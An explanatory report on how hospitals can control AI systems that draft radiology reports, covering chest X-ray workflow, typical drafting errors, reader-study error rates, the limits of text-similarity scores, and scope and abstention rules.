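# Process controls for deploying automatic medical report generation in clinical practice

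## What report-drafting systems do and how a report is made

Automatic medical report generation uses AI software to draft a medical report, usually from an X-ray or scan, for a clinician to check, correct and sign. Most of the evidence comes from radiology, and much of it concerns chest X-rays. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026), a systematic review, included 101 studies. Chest X-rays were the subject of 36, and the others covered CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, pathology and several smaller fields.

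The text is a draft report until a clinician reviews it. It becomes a signed report when a named clinician takes responsibility for it, and other doctors then rely on it to treat the patient. Process controls are the limits, tests and checks that a hospital applies to how a draft becomes a signed report.

### One chest X-ray, without a draft and with one

Suppose a general practitioner requests a chest X-ray for a patient with a persistent cough. The request goes into the radiology information system, the software a department uses to book and track its work. A radiographer takes the image, and the machine sends it to the hospital's image archive, called the picture archiving and communication system (PACS). A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images, opens the image from a worklist, looks up the patient's history in the electronic patient record and compares the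 image with any earlier ones. The radiologist then dictates the report into reporting software, which turns the speech into text.

The report's two main parts are the findings, which describe what is in the image, and the impression, which explains what it means for the patient. The radiologist reads and signs the text, and the software files it in the patient record. The general practitioner then uses the report to decide whether to prescribe an antibiotic, order a CT scan, refer the patient to a cancer clinic or do nothing. Few general practitioners study the image themselves, so a mistake in the text directly affects the decision. In England, the median wait for a chest X-ray report was two days in March 2026, and 28% of reports arrived on the same day as the X-ray, according to NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2026).

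*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes how draft reports reach radiologists at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago. As soon as the radiographer finishes, the patient record system sends the image and some clinical data to a server. The server runs the model, which takes a median of three seconds, and puts the draft into a template in PowerScribe, the reporting software the radiologists already use. A radiologist who selects that template edits the draft instead of dictating a report. A separate database records the draft, whether the radiologist used it, the final text and the time taken.

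Signing and filing are unchanged, but the text now exists before the radiologist has formed a view of the image. A radiologist writing a report has to look at the image for something to write, whereas one checking a draft can glance quickly and click to approve it. This allows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

Hospitals also differ in how many people check a draft before the report is issued. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Chinese hospitals where a junior radiologist edited the draft and a senior radiologist then revised and issued the report. The Northwestern team measured reporting time only on films that a radiologist had reported without a trainee, so one person checked each draft.

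### Three tasks that carry different risks

Vendors and researchers use "report generation" to mean at least three kinds of work, and a hospital that doesn't distinguish between them will put its checks in the wrong places.

Image-to-report generation means writing a full report directly from the images. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) divides radiology into nine stages, from ordering the test to following up the patient. Image-to-report generation does the seventh and eighth, interpretation and report writing, in one step. Its drafts can contain an omission, which is a relevant finding in the image that is missing from the text, or an unsupported finding, which is a statement without evidence in the image or record. Nobody can reliably detect either by reading the draft, so the radiologist has to read the images as if there were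 no draft.

Impression generation starts after the radiologist has interpreted the images and dictated the findings, and the software writes only the impression, or conclusion. Rad AI, a US company, sells Impressions, a product that does this in the radiologist's own phrasing, according to Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026). The software can omit or overstate a finding, or recommend the wrong follow-up. The radiologist can check the impression against the findings they just dictated, but errors are still a risk because the impression is the part a busy referring doctor is most likely to read.

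Restructuring sorts a clinician's existing text into a template or tidies its wording. The dangers are small changes with large effects, such as dropping a "no" or changing "left" to "right", but a reviewer can compare the result with the original line by line. None of these tasks is ambient scribing, in which a tool listens to a conversation between clinician and patient and writes it up.

The review by Huang and colleagues separates the tasks because the clinician's responsibility and the likely failures differ between them, and it criticises earlier reviews for not doing so consistently. Evidence must also be kept separate, since a trial in which restructuring saved time is not evidence of how often an image-to-report system misses a lung nodule.

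A single product can span several of these categories. Presto, from the US company HOPPR, takes findings from whichever image-reading models a practice has chosen and writes them into the radiologist's own template, which amounts to image-to-report generation in two steps. It also sorts dictated text and copies measurements from ultrasound worksheets, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026). A hospital that buys such a tool needs to set separate controls for each function.

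### How a model produces a draft

Most image-to-report systems join two neural networks. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a text decoder turns those numbers into sentences.

The Northwestern model is small, with an encoder of 86 million adjustable parameters and a decoder of 125 million. The software crops the current film and one earlier film and places them side by side in a square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The encoder divides this square into 4,096 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each patch into a list of numbers. It then adjusts each list based on the others, so that a pale patch at the base of a lung is treated differently from one over the heart. The decoder receives the adjusted lists and a short text prompt, which gives the type of examination, the reason for it, the earlier examination and the time since, and the radiologist's name. The name is presumably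 included so that the wording matches that radiologist's habits.

The decoder then writes one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the image, the prompt and the words so far, and the software picks from the likely ones. The probability of a whole report of T words is the product of these steps:

p(report | image, prompt) = p(w₁ | image, prompt) × p(w₂ | w₁, image, prompt) × … × p(w_T | w₁ … w_T₋₁, image, prompt)

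Developers train the model on many past films paired with the reports radiologists wrote for them, adjusting its parameters to make the words of those reports more probable.

This is why fluent text is no sign of a correct reading. The preceding words strongly guide the choice of the next word, even when the image features are weak or wrong. Past reports contain "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" (no fluid and no escaped air around the lung) so often that a decoder can produce the phrase for a patient who has a small pneumothorax. The basic training score also doesn't weight mistakes by their clinical importance, so a wrong "left" counts as one wrong word in a report of perhaps sixty. Developers have ways to counter this. Bai and colleagues, for instance, pass the results of a separate diagnostic model to the model that writes the text.

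In their study, expert raters also compared reports on 300 chest X-rays, some written by the team's model, Janus-Pro-CXR, and some originally issued by hospitals. The raters had trouble telling the two apart by language alone. When they judged overall merit, three or more raters preferred the model's version in only 15.3% of cases. Preference is a loose measure, since a rater may reject an accurate report for being less complete. Still, the model nearly matched the radiologists' writing but not the content of their reports.

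Such a model is cheap to run. Janus-Pro-CXR has one billion parameters and processes an X-ray in one to two seconds on a laptop with an ordinary graphics card. A department could therefore start generating drafts long before it has a way to check them.

### Why departments want drafts

Hospitals in England carried out 50.8 million imaging tests in the year to March 2026, including about 8 million chest X-rays, according to provisional NHS England figures. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which every UK radiology department answered, puts the shortage of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and forecasts that it will reach 40% by 2030. Complex imaging in England, mainly CT and MRI, grew by 9% in a year, while the UK's consultant workforce grew by 4.3%. More than a million studies in 2024/25 were not reported within the 28-day target.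 To keep up, UK departments spent £362 million in 2025 on outside companies, overtime and temporary staff, more than it would have cost to employ enough consultants to fill the shortage.

Waits in the United States are shorter but follow the same trend. The average time from scan to interpretation for Medicare patients (mostly people over 65) rose from about 2.2 hours in 2014 to 4.6 hours in 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Imaging delays surge as radiology workforce hits limits*. An update from the same research group, the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, found a further 27% rise for outpatient imaging in 2024, as Imaging Technology News (2026) reported. That implies an average of about six hours. The 2024 rise was 35.4% for plain X-rays and fluoroscopy (live X-ray imaging).

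The need is clearer than how much drafts can help. At Northwestern, radiologists who used drafts finished a report 15.5% faster, and in the trial by Bai and colleagues, junior radiologists saved 18.3% of their reporting time. Both savings were just under half a minute per film. When a report takes two or three minutes to write but two days to arrive, nearly all of the delay is time in a queue, so drafts shorten the wait only if radiologists use the time saved to read more films.

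The possible gain also depends on how much of the working day radiologists spend on reporting. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of Rad AI, puts the share at 75 to 80%, while the Royal College of Radiologists puts it at 48% for UK consultants. At 48%, cutting reporting time by 15 to 18% would free 7 to 9% of a consultant's time, but only if the savings on plain X-rays carried over to CT and MRI, where demand is growing fastest.

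UK departments have little experience of using AI to draft reports so far. In the census, 11% used it this way, and 24% of those said it had reduced their workload. That was the best result for any use of AI in the census, though it comes from few departments and reflects their clinical directors' impressions. The college groups report drafting with administrative uses such as staff rotas. That is reasonable for restructuring, but generating a report from an image is interpretation, and a hospital that treats it as administration is likely to check it too little.

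### What is on sale and what is under study

By late 2026 the large reporting platforms were adding drafting as a feature. Rad AI expects its reporting software to cover 20% of the US market, or more than 80 million examinations a year, and plans to show findings and draft text from partner companies' image models inside it, according to Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026). The company's projection counts examinations that pass through the software, whether or not AI drafts any of the report. DeepHealth, another US vendor, sells a package that combines speech recognition, AI findings, AI-written impressions and quality checks, as announced in Imaging Technology News' *DeepHealth Launches Reporting Pro to Automate Radiology Report Writing* (2026).

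Systems that write the whole report from images are at an earlier stage. Aidoc's First Read, which drafts text from chest X-rays, has the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation, which is for promising devices and does not permit their sale (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). HOPPR offers development teams a model that describes three-dimensional chest CT scans in prose (Imaging Technology News, *New AI Model for Chest CT Exams Now Available from HOPPR*, 2026). Northwestern trained its model on its own records and runs it in its own hospitals, which few others can do.

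### The controls, in the order a draft meets them

The first control applies before anyone takes the X-ray. The hospital decides which examinations, patients and users the system may serve, within the system's intended use. The intended use is the patients, examinations, users and purpose for which the maker says it designed the system. If the hospital allows drafts only for adults, a child's X-ray goes to the radiologist without a draft.

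Before using drafts in patient care, the hospital tests the system on its own patients' cases. One way is shadow deployment, in which the system runs on live cases but clinicians do not see its output. Once drafts are in clinical use, software checks each one for errors it can detect, such as an impression that contradicts the findings. The radiologist then compares the draft with the image, corrects it and signs it.

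A second reader audits a sample of signed reports to estimate the residual error rate, which is the share that still contain a critical error. A critical error is one that would change the patient's immediate care if a doctor believed it. Repeated audits can also reveal drift, a change in performance as patients, scanners, practice or software change. The hospital tests each new version of the model before switching to it. When someone finds an error in a signed report, the radiologist attaches a correction, called an addendum, and tells the treating doctor. The hospital logs the case and reports it to the maker and, where the law requires, to the regulator.

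## How drafts go wrong, and how often

A quick read-through of a draft can catch only the mistakes that are visible in the text. The radiologist can find the others only by comparing the text with the image. The table sorts the common errors into these two groups, with a made-up example of each error.

| Error | Example | What a checker needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The film shows a small pneumothorax and the draft doesn't mention it | The image |
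| Unsupported finding | The draft reports pneumonia in a patient with clear lungs | The image |
| Wrong side | Fluid around the right lung becomes "left pleural effusion" | The image, unless the draft or the request also names the correct side |
| Wrong severity | "Small effusion" when fluid fills half the chest | The image |
| Invented comparison | "Unchanged since the previous film" on a patient's first X-ray | The patient's record, or both images if an earlier one exists |
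| Misplaced tube or line | The draft describes a feeding tube as well placed when its tip is in the airway | The image |
| Contradictory impression | The findings describe pneumonia and the impression reads "no acute disease" | The text, though only the image settles which part is right |

Real drafts mix these errors with correct statements. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study* describes a draft that correctly reported a broken left collarbone, which was missing from the radiologist's own report. The draft also reported a left pneumothorax that none of three reference radiologists saw, and it referred to a CT scan although the model had received only an X-ray. Anyone who knew the model's inputs could have questioned the reference to a CT scan, but the pneumothorax is harder to doubt from the text because an injury that breaks a collarbone can also let air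 out of the lung.

Invented comparisons probably come from the training reports, in which radiologists routinely compare a film with the last one. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, had two physicians review drafts for 22 chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital. Of the baseline model's 22 drafts, 20 contained an unsupported comparison with an earlier film and 15 contained an unsupported statement about a device or procedure, although only three cases involved a support device. Their redesigned model reduced these counts to 9 and 7, but 20 of its 22 drafts still had at least one wrong or unsupported statement. The sample is tiny and the team could not fully verify that the reviewers worked blind, so the counts are better evidence of the type of error than of its frequency.

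### Error rates on chest X-rays

Nobody can yet give a single error rate for AI drafts. In a systematic review published in September 2026, Huang and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate in 15 of 101 studies, high in 72, serious in 14 and low in none. Six studies gave safety results that the reviewers could interpret clinically, but their definitions and denominators differed too much, so the reviewers did not pool the results and rated the certainty of the evidence very low.

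Researchers were also vague about failures. The reviewers had high or serious concerns about all 68 studies they assessed as technical validations, because of how the researchers handled cases where the model produced no draft or an unusable one. Leaving those cases out makes a system look safer than it is.

The review includes one unusually large study, *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model* (Hong, Ham and colleagues, 2025), in which four radiologists rated reports on 2,145 chest X-rays, producing 8,580 ratings for each source of reports. The raters would have signed 70.5% of the domain-specific model's reports without changes, compared with 73.3% of those by radiologists and 29.6% of those by GPT-4Vision, a general-purpose model.

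In the review's summary table, raters marked a false positive in 11.3% of their ratings of the model's reports (971 of 8,580) and 9.7% of their ratings of the radiologists' reports. They marked a missed finding in 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively. The review's running text gives 1,527 as the number of AI false positives, but that is the count of missed findings for the radiologists' reports. Four people rated each film, so the 8,580 ratings are not all independent.

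A high acceptance rate can hide many missed findings. EMJ's *Generative AI Model Could Enhance Reporting of Chest Radiographs* reports that the model detected 95.3% of pneumothoraces, but its sensitivity across all 13 findings on the researchers' list was 83.2%, so it missed about one finding in six. Acceptance can also rise because people get used to a system. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes an experiment with five radiologists and a model called KARA-CXR. The share of drafts they accepted unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, which the researchers took as a sign of growing confidence.

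The share of drafts judged acceptable also depends on the standard used. Seven thoracic radiologists in South Korea judged more than 85% of KARA-CXR's reports acceptable, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*. ReachMD gives the figure as 88.4%, compared with 89.2% for radiologists' reports. The model's reports did worse than the radiologists' under the stricter test of acceptance without revision. The model was also more sensitive but less specific than the radiologists for abnormalities that need follow-up.

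### How much depends on the model

The choice of model matters more than any of this. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on chest X-rays from 478 emergency patients in Seoul. Three thoracic radiologists rated the drafts and the original reports without knowing the source. In the table, a serious miss is one that a rater considered both clinically significant and unacceptable. Invented content is information that cannot come from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison or a measurement. Nine patients had a pneumothorax on CT.

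| Source of report | Serious misses | Invented content | Clear language | Pneumothoraces reported, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 5.3% | 0.3% | 82.9% | 7 |
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 0.1% | 78.1% | 7 |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 5.4% | 69.7% | 2 |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 17.4% | 78.4% | 5 |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 12.3% | 88.4% | 4 |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 11.0% | 88.0% | 0 |

Lingshu's reports were among the clearest but had the most serious misses. One report left out a large right pneumothorax in a 26-year-old man with chest pain. A reviewer who judged drafts by how well they were written would have trusted Lingshu's despite these misses.

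AIRead's result is striking but should be interpreted with caution. Its maker, Soombit.ai, is among the study's affiliations. Residents wrote most of the radiologists' reports, and a national strike later left senior radiologists covering emergency shifts on top of their usual work. The radiologists' reports had a median length of five words, which left little room for detail. Blinding was probably imperfect too, because MedGemma's reports, with a median length of 275 words, would be easy to distinguish from Korean emergency reports.

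Error rates ranged from 5% to 43% on the same films, so a hospital can't apply one product's error rate to another. Hong found a similar spread across four models, according to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, with acceptability from 28% to 67% and unsupported content in 5% to 55% of reports.

### MAIRA-X against the original reports

Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic developed MAIRA-X, the successor to MAIRA-2, on 2.4 million chest X-ray studies from Mayo's archive. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) reports their reader study.

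The team chose 600 past studies. Half matched the expected mix of patients, and the other half were all of patients with at least one line or tube, such as a central venous catheter or a breathing tube. Nine radiologists reviewed them, three to each study. In a blinded comparison, they looked at the images, the AI draft and the original report, then marked missing sentences and corrected wrong ones, ignoring style. The team excluded 39 studies with incomplete reviews, leaving 561. It classed errors as critical if they might affect care or require a call to the treating doctor, a somewhat broader definition than errors that would change immediate care.

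| Measure | AI drafts | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical errors per report | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Errors of any kind per report | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Reports with a critical error | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Reports with a critical error, after senior consensus | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Reports with an omission | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| Reports with a wrong sentence | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Reports needing no change | 79.3% | 84.6% |

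Most of the gap comes from omissions. The drafts were nearly as good as the originals in what they stated, but they left out more.

The radiologists often disagreed. In both kinds of report, more than 80% of the flagged errors were marked by only one of the three reviewers. The three most senior radiologists therefore re-read every case that anyone had marked as critical, and decided by majority. This removed some critical errors that were differences of opinion, and both error rates fell, but the rate for originals fell by a larger proportion. Before the re-read, AI drafts were about one and a half times as likely as originals to contain a critical error, and afterwards they were about two and a half times as likely.

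The model was particularly weak on misplaced lines and tubes. Only 7.7% of the lines and tubes in Mayo's data were in the wrong position, so the model had few examples to learn from. These are also the cases where a doctor may need to act at once. One report in the study described a central line as having moved but omitted that its tip had looped back on itself and needed repositioning. Sharma and colleagues advise radiologists to check every placement on the image, regardless of the draft.

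The films in the reader study came from a single site, and 91.5% of patients in the wider dataset were White. Half the sample was selected to have lines or tubes, so the overall rates do not represent normal practice. Both the drafts and the originals did better on the half that did. The team did not measure reporting time. It also did not test automation bias, so the study shows how many errors the drafts contained but not how many a radiologist would have left uncorrected.

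These rates are still far below those of earlier systems. Sharma and colleagues cite a critical error rate of 18% for Flamingo-CXR, an older Google model, though the films and readers differed, so the figures are only loosely comparable. According to the review by Huang and colleagues, at least half the raters in the Flamingo-CXR study judged the AI report equivalent or preferable to the clinician's in 77.7% of cases in one dataset and 56.1% in another. Both the AI and the human reports contained clinically significant errors.

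### When the input is text

Software that restructures an existing report does not have to interpret an image, which is the hardest part of the task. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues, 2026), a language model sorted German radiology reports into templates. Five radiology residents compared the output with the source reports, field by field. They flagged unsupported content in 5 of 513 radiography reports (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%), and left 88.7% of the fields unchanged.

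Lost content was more common than unsupported content. In the 50 lowest-scoring reports of each type, incomplete transcription was the main error in 31 radiography and 32 CT reports, while unsupported content was the main error in one radiography and three CT reports. A reviewer can at least see a field left at "not mentioned" and look for the missing sentence in the source.

The low rates apply only to reports for which the residents considered the template appropriate. In a separate test, the software chose an appropriate template for 82.3% of reports, but for only 54.1% of those covering several body regions. The residents also treated the original report as correct, so if the radiologist had missed a nodule, a faithful restructuring would omit it too and still count as error-free.

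For the same reason, the 1.0% is not directly comparable with the rates for drafts written from images. AIRead's 0.3% rate for invented content excludes ordinary misreadings, such as reporting fluid that isn't there. A restructuring tool can add such a finding only by departing from its source text, which the reviewer also has.

Impression generation also starts from text, but the software has to select what matters. In one study covered by the systematic review, radiologists changed about 12 words in a model's impression and took 18 seconds, compared with 6 words and 12 seconds in the radiologist baseline. Some of those edits will have been stylistic, so the figures are better evidence of extra work than of danger.

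### Why text-similarity scores do not measure safety

Many technical papers report none of these errors. They give a score for how closely the draft's wording matches the report a radiologist wrote for the same image. The best known is BLEU, which researchers devised for machine translation. It counts how many of the draft's single words, and runs of two, three and four words, also appear in the reference report:

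BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ is the share of two-word runs that match, and so on. B is a penalty for drafts shorter than the reference and equals 1 when the lengths are the same.

If a radiologist writes "There is a small left pneumothorax. No pleural effusion.", a draft might read "There is a small right pneumothorax. No pleural effusion." Eight of the draft's nine words match, as do six of eight two-word runs, four of seven three-word runs and two of six four-word runs, so its BLEU score, which measures this overlap, is about 0.60. Another draft reads "Minimal air beside the left lung, without fluid." It is correct but scores zero, because the only word it shares with the radiologist's report is "left". A doctor who acted on the higher-scoring draft could put a chest drain into the wrong side.

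For comparison, Fan and colleagues' redesigned model scored 0.118 on a standard set of American chest X-rays, tying for the best score among the systems compared. It had the highest BLEU score on a second public dataset, but two other systems matched the radiologists more closely on which diseases were present. At the Chinese hospital, the model's score for agreement on disease labels, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.483 to 0.071.

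Templates make the problem worse. Most chest X-ray reports contain the same normal phrases, so a model can get a respectable score by repeating them for every patient, including one with a tumour. Sharma and colleagues note that BLEU and a similar measure, ROUGE, can give high scores to templated or even random sentences. *Cross-Domain Chest Radiograph Report Generation Under Dataset Shift*, an audit from October 2026, also cautions that word-overlap measures can miss important omissions.

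Newer scores are meant to compare clinical content. RadGraph F1 checks whether the draft contains the same findings as the reference, linked in the same way to body parts and descriptions. Alzughaibi (2026), in *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, tested the RadVLM model on 3,000 chest X-rays and found a mean RadGraph F1 of 0.251 for its findings. RadGraph F1 is more informative than BLEU, but it still assumes the radiologist's report is correct and doesn't weight errors by the harm they could do. A hospital reading a vendor's evidence should look for reviews in which people viewed the image and counted the draft's critical errors and omissions.

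### Radiologists' own errors

Human reports are an imperfect reference. In the MAIRA-X study, reviewers wanted to change about 15% of the original reports and found a critical error in 3.0%. In Seoul, raters recorded a serious miss in 13.9% of their ratings of radiologists' reports. Hong's raters would not have signed 26.7% of their colleagues' reports as written. These figures differ because the patients, raters and definitions differ, so an error rate for AI drafts means little unless the same people have also judged human reports on the same films.

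Even that comparison is only a step towards the one that matters to patients. A treating doctor acts on the signed report, so the test is whether signed reports contain fewer or more critical errors when radiologists start from drafts. Let D be the share of drafts with a critical error, H the share of signed reports with one when radiologists work without drafts, and c the share of faulty drafts that reviewers put right. If reviewers introduce no new errors, the residual error rate with drafts is D × (1 − c). Drafts then make reports no worse as long as

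c ≥ 1 − H/D

With the first MAIRA-X figures, D is 4.6% and H is 3.0%, so reviewers would have to correct 35% of the faulty drafts to break even. With the senior radiologists' figures, D is 3.1% and H is 1.2%, so reviewers would have to correct 61%.

The errors are not spread evenly, so either target may be harder for a trained radiologist to meet than it sounds. Films with lines and tubes were harder for both MAIRA-X and the original radiologists, so a reviewer may well struggle with the same films where the draft is wrong. The Seoul study had ten patients with miliary nodules, tiny spots scattered through the lungs that are hard to see on an X-ray. Neither the five models nor the radiologists reported the nodules in any of the ten, so reviewing a draft would have done little for those patients.

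There is little research on how well reviewers correct drafts. Only 15 of the 101 studies in the systematic review had clinicians working with AI text as they drafted, and only five were prospective or took place in real workflows. Huang and colleagues did compare signed reports written with and without drafts at Northwestern.

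## Limits on what the system may draft

A hospital can prevent some errors by stopping the system from drafting certain text. MAIRA-X was weak on misplaced lines and tubes, so a department with a similar model could let it describe the lungs and leave all lines and tubes to the radiologist. This kind of rule, a scope limit, can restrict which cases get a draft, which statements a draft may contain, or who may use a draft and issue the report. The manufacturer's intended use sets the widest scope, and a hospital can choose a narrower one.

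### Which examinations get a draft

A limit on cases normally specifies the examination type, the patient's age, the scanner, the setting and the urgency. It is meant to prevent the system from drafting reports on images for which nobody has measured its errors. For example, the heart looks larger on a bedside film than on a standard film because the patient is often lying down and the mobile machine takes the image from the front. A model trained on standard films may therefore report an enlarged heart in a patient who doesn't have one.

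Limits on what the system may draft can exclude a good part of the workload. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, a commercial product that scores chest X-rays for ten abnormalities, at two Dutch hospitals (*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, 2024). They started with one film from each of 2,141 patients and excluded 297 bedside films, 102 films of children, 61 films from other hospitals and 11 that didn't show the whole chest. The study therefore provides no evidence for using the product on these kinds of films, which made up 22% of the total.

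The setting matters because it changes the mix of patients. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of software that sorts normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. In general-population screening, the software detected an estimated 99.9% of abnormal films and correctly cleared nearly all normal ones. Among hospital patients, the estimates were 96.2% and 70%. The products and study methods also differed, so the mix of patients may not explain the whole gap, but a hospital shouldn't rely on screening results to predict how the software will perform in its emergency department.

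The hospital needs to decide separately how to handle urgent cases. The system drafts a report in seconds, so an emergency doctor who can see the draft may treat the patient before a radiologist has looked at the film. The hospital can exclude urgent films from drafting or hide every draft from the treating team until a radiologist signs the report.

### Which statements a draft may contain

*Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (May 2026) gives the most detailed plan for limiting what the system may state. Kazemzadeh and Naderi, who work at Xylemed, a company in Dubai, describe a system in which important sentences keep a link to their evidence. The paper presents a design, not a trial, and reports no patient outcomes or accuracy measurements.

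One example is a sentence reporting that a 7 mm solid nodule in the upper right lung hasn't changed since the previous CT scan. With that sentence, the software stores the nodule's current measurement and location (series 3, image 142), the matching image from the earlier scan (series 2, image 138), the date of that scan and a note that a radiologist approved the match. A reviewer can open both images and check the comparison.

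The software may draft an impression only from findings that a radiologist has confirmed or that have linked evidence. It flags unsupported claims and labels each piece of text with its source, such as a radiologist's measurement or a model's output. If an earlier scan is missing or was done with a different technique, the radiologist sees that limitation before accepting a comparison.

A hospital could apply the comparison rule without building the rest. If the model received no earlier image, the template would have no comparison field. This would target the unsupported comparisons that Fan and colleagues found. The software has to keep the finding when it removes the comparison. If it deleted the whole sentence "small left effusion, unchanged", the report would omit the effusion.

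The proposal has two weaknesses. First, the linked evidence can come from AI, so a model could mistake a shadow for a nodule and outline it, and the software would treat the outline as support. Requiring a radiologist to confirm every finding before the software writes an impression would be safer, though slower. Second, a finding missing from the draft has no sentence to link to evidence. Kazemzadeh and Naderi acknowledge that statements of normal findings often have no specific image object to link to, and they rely on templates and human review for these. Their design is therefore better suited to catching unsupported findings than omissions, and omissions accounted for most of the gap between MAIRA-X drafts and radiologists' reports.

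A hospital may also bar the system from drafting recommendations, because the right advice depends on more than the image. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. The ban should cover "no follow-up needed" as well as advice to act.

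### Who may use a draft and who must sign

A sensible rule is to give drafts only to people who could report that examination without one, because someone who can't interpret the images can't tell what the draft has left out. A trainee may use drafts if a qualified radiologist also reads the images. The hospital can enforce this with separate login permissions for opening drafts and signing reports.

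Who may sign a report differs between countries. In the UK, suitably trained sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, can issue reports within an agreed scope. In the United States, the interpreting physician signs, according to Elnaeem's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026). Kazemzadeh and Naderi rule out any report without human sign-off.

### How software enforces the limits

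Staff can easily forget a written policy on a busy shift, so the software should apply the limits before the model runs. Medical images use a file format called DICOM, which also has fields for the type of scan, body part, view, machine and patient's date of birth. The software can compare these fields with a list of permitted values, and it should withhold the draft if a value is missing or not on the list.

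Some of this information depends on what staff enter, so it can be wrong. Schalekamp and colleagues used visual inspection as well as DICOM fields to decide which films to exclude. Software can similarly check whether the whole chest is visible, whether the exposure is adequate and whether the patient has moved.

An image can also be sharp but unlike the films in the validation set. The software can detect this by comparing the numbers that the image encoder produces for the new film with those for the validation films, and reject the film if they are too far apart. The hospital has to test this cut-off too, since a film that shows a rare disease can still produce numbers close to those of the validation films.

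When the software withholds a draft, the radiologist should see a blank report and a short reason:

| Check | Example | Message to the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The patient is a child | No draft: patient under 18 |
| Missing data | The file has no date of birth | No draft: age unknown |
| Image quality | The film cuts off the base of a lung | No draft: incomplete image |
| Unfamiliar image | The chest has an unusual shape after surgery | No draft: outside tested range |
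| Low confidence | The model's score falls below the cut-off | No draft: model uncertain |

When the system produces no draft, the report should open blank. Many reporting templates already contain phrases describing normal findings, and a radiologist could mistake this default text for an AI reading.

### A child's X-ray and an adult model

Suppose a two-year-old with a cough has a chest X-ray in the emergency department, and the hospital's model has been tested only on adults. The thymus, a gland in the upper chest, is large at this age and can widen the shadow between the lungs. The model might describe the shadow as a mass, and a doctor who believed the draft report could order an unnecessary CT scan.

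When a child has an X-ray, the software calculates the child's age from the date of birth and the examination date. Because the patient is under 18, the software doesn't send the image to the model. The X-ray goes into the normal worklist with the message "No draft: patient under 18", and the radiologist reports it as usual. The software records each refusal so that the department can count them.

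The age rule can fail if the recorded date of birth is wrong. Some hospitals register an unidentified patient with a placeholder such as 1 January 1900. A child registered this way would appear to be 126 years old and would pass an "18 or over" test. The software should also reject implausibly high ages, and the unfamiliar-image check might catch the child's small chest. If a draft still appears, the radiologist needs a button to discard it and report the failure.

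Extending the model to children would require evidence from children. Only two of the 11 studies in the review by Vasilev and colleagues included patients under 18.

### Letting the model abstain

A case can meet every rule and the model can still be too uncertain about it, in which case the model abstains, producing no draft. The hospital sets a cut-off on some measure of confidence. A stricter cut-off gives fewer drafts but should also give fewer errors.

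Schalekamp and colleagues measured this trade-off for a simpler task, identifying normal chest X-rays. Lunit's product gives each of ten abnormalities a score from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated:

normality = 100 − the highest of the ten abnormality scores

A film counted as normal if its normality score exceeded a threshold, and two thresholds were tested on 1,670 films. Urgent findings included pneumonia-like shadows and suspected tumours.

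| | Strict threshold | Maker's default |
|---|---|---|
| Films called normal | 314 | 753 |
| Cut in total reporting workload | 15% | 36% |
| Urgent findings missed | 4 | 28 |
| Critical findings missed | 0 | 0 |

The looser setting added 439 films and 24 urgent misses, about one miss for every 18 extra films, compared with one for every 79 films at the strict setting. The maker designed the default setting for finding disease, not for clearing normal films, so a hospital can't assume that a product's default setting suits a new use.

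Confidence scores may also fail to flag abnormalities that the product doesn't look for. The researchers suggest that this may explain one of the four misses at the strict setting, a mass at the root of the lung that a CT scan confirmed. A text generator's word probabilities are a poor measure of confidence too, because stock phrases for normal findings can score highly even when the model has misread the film.

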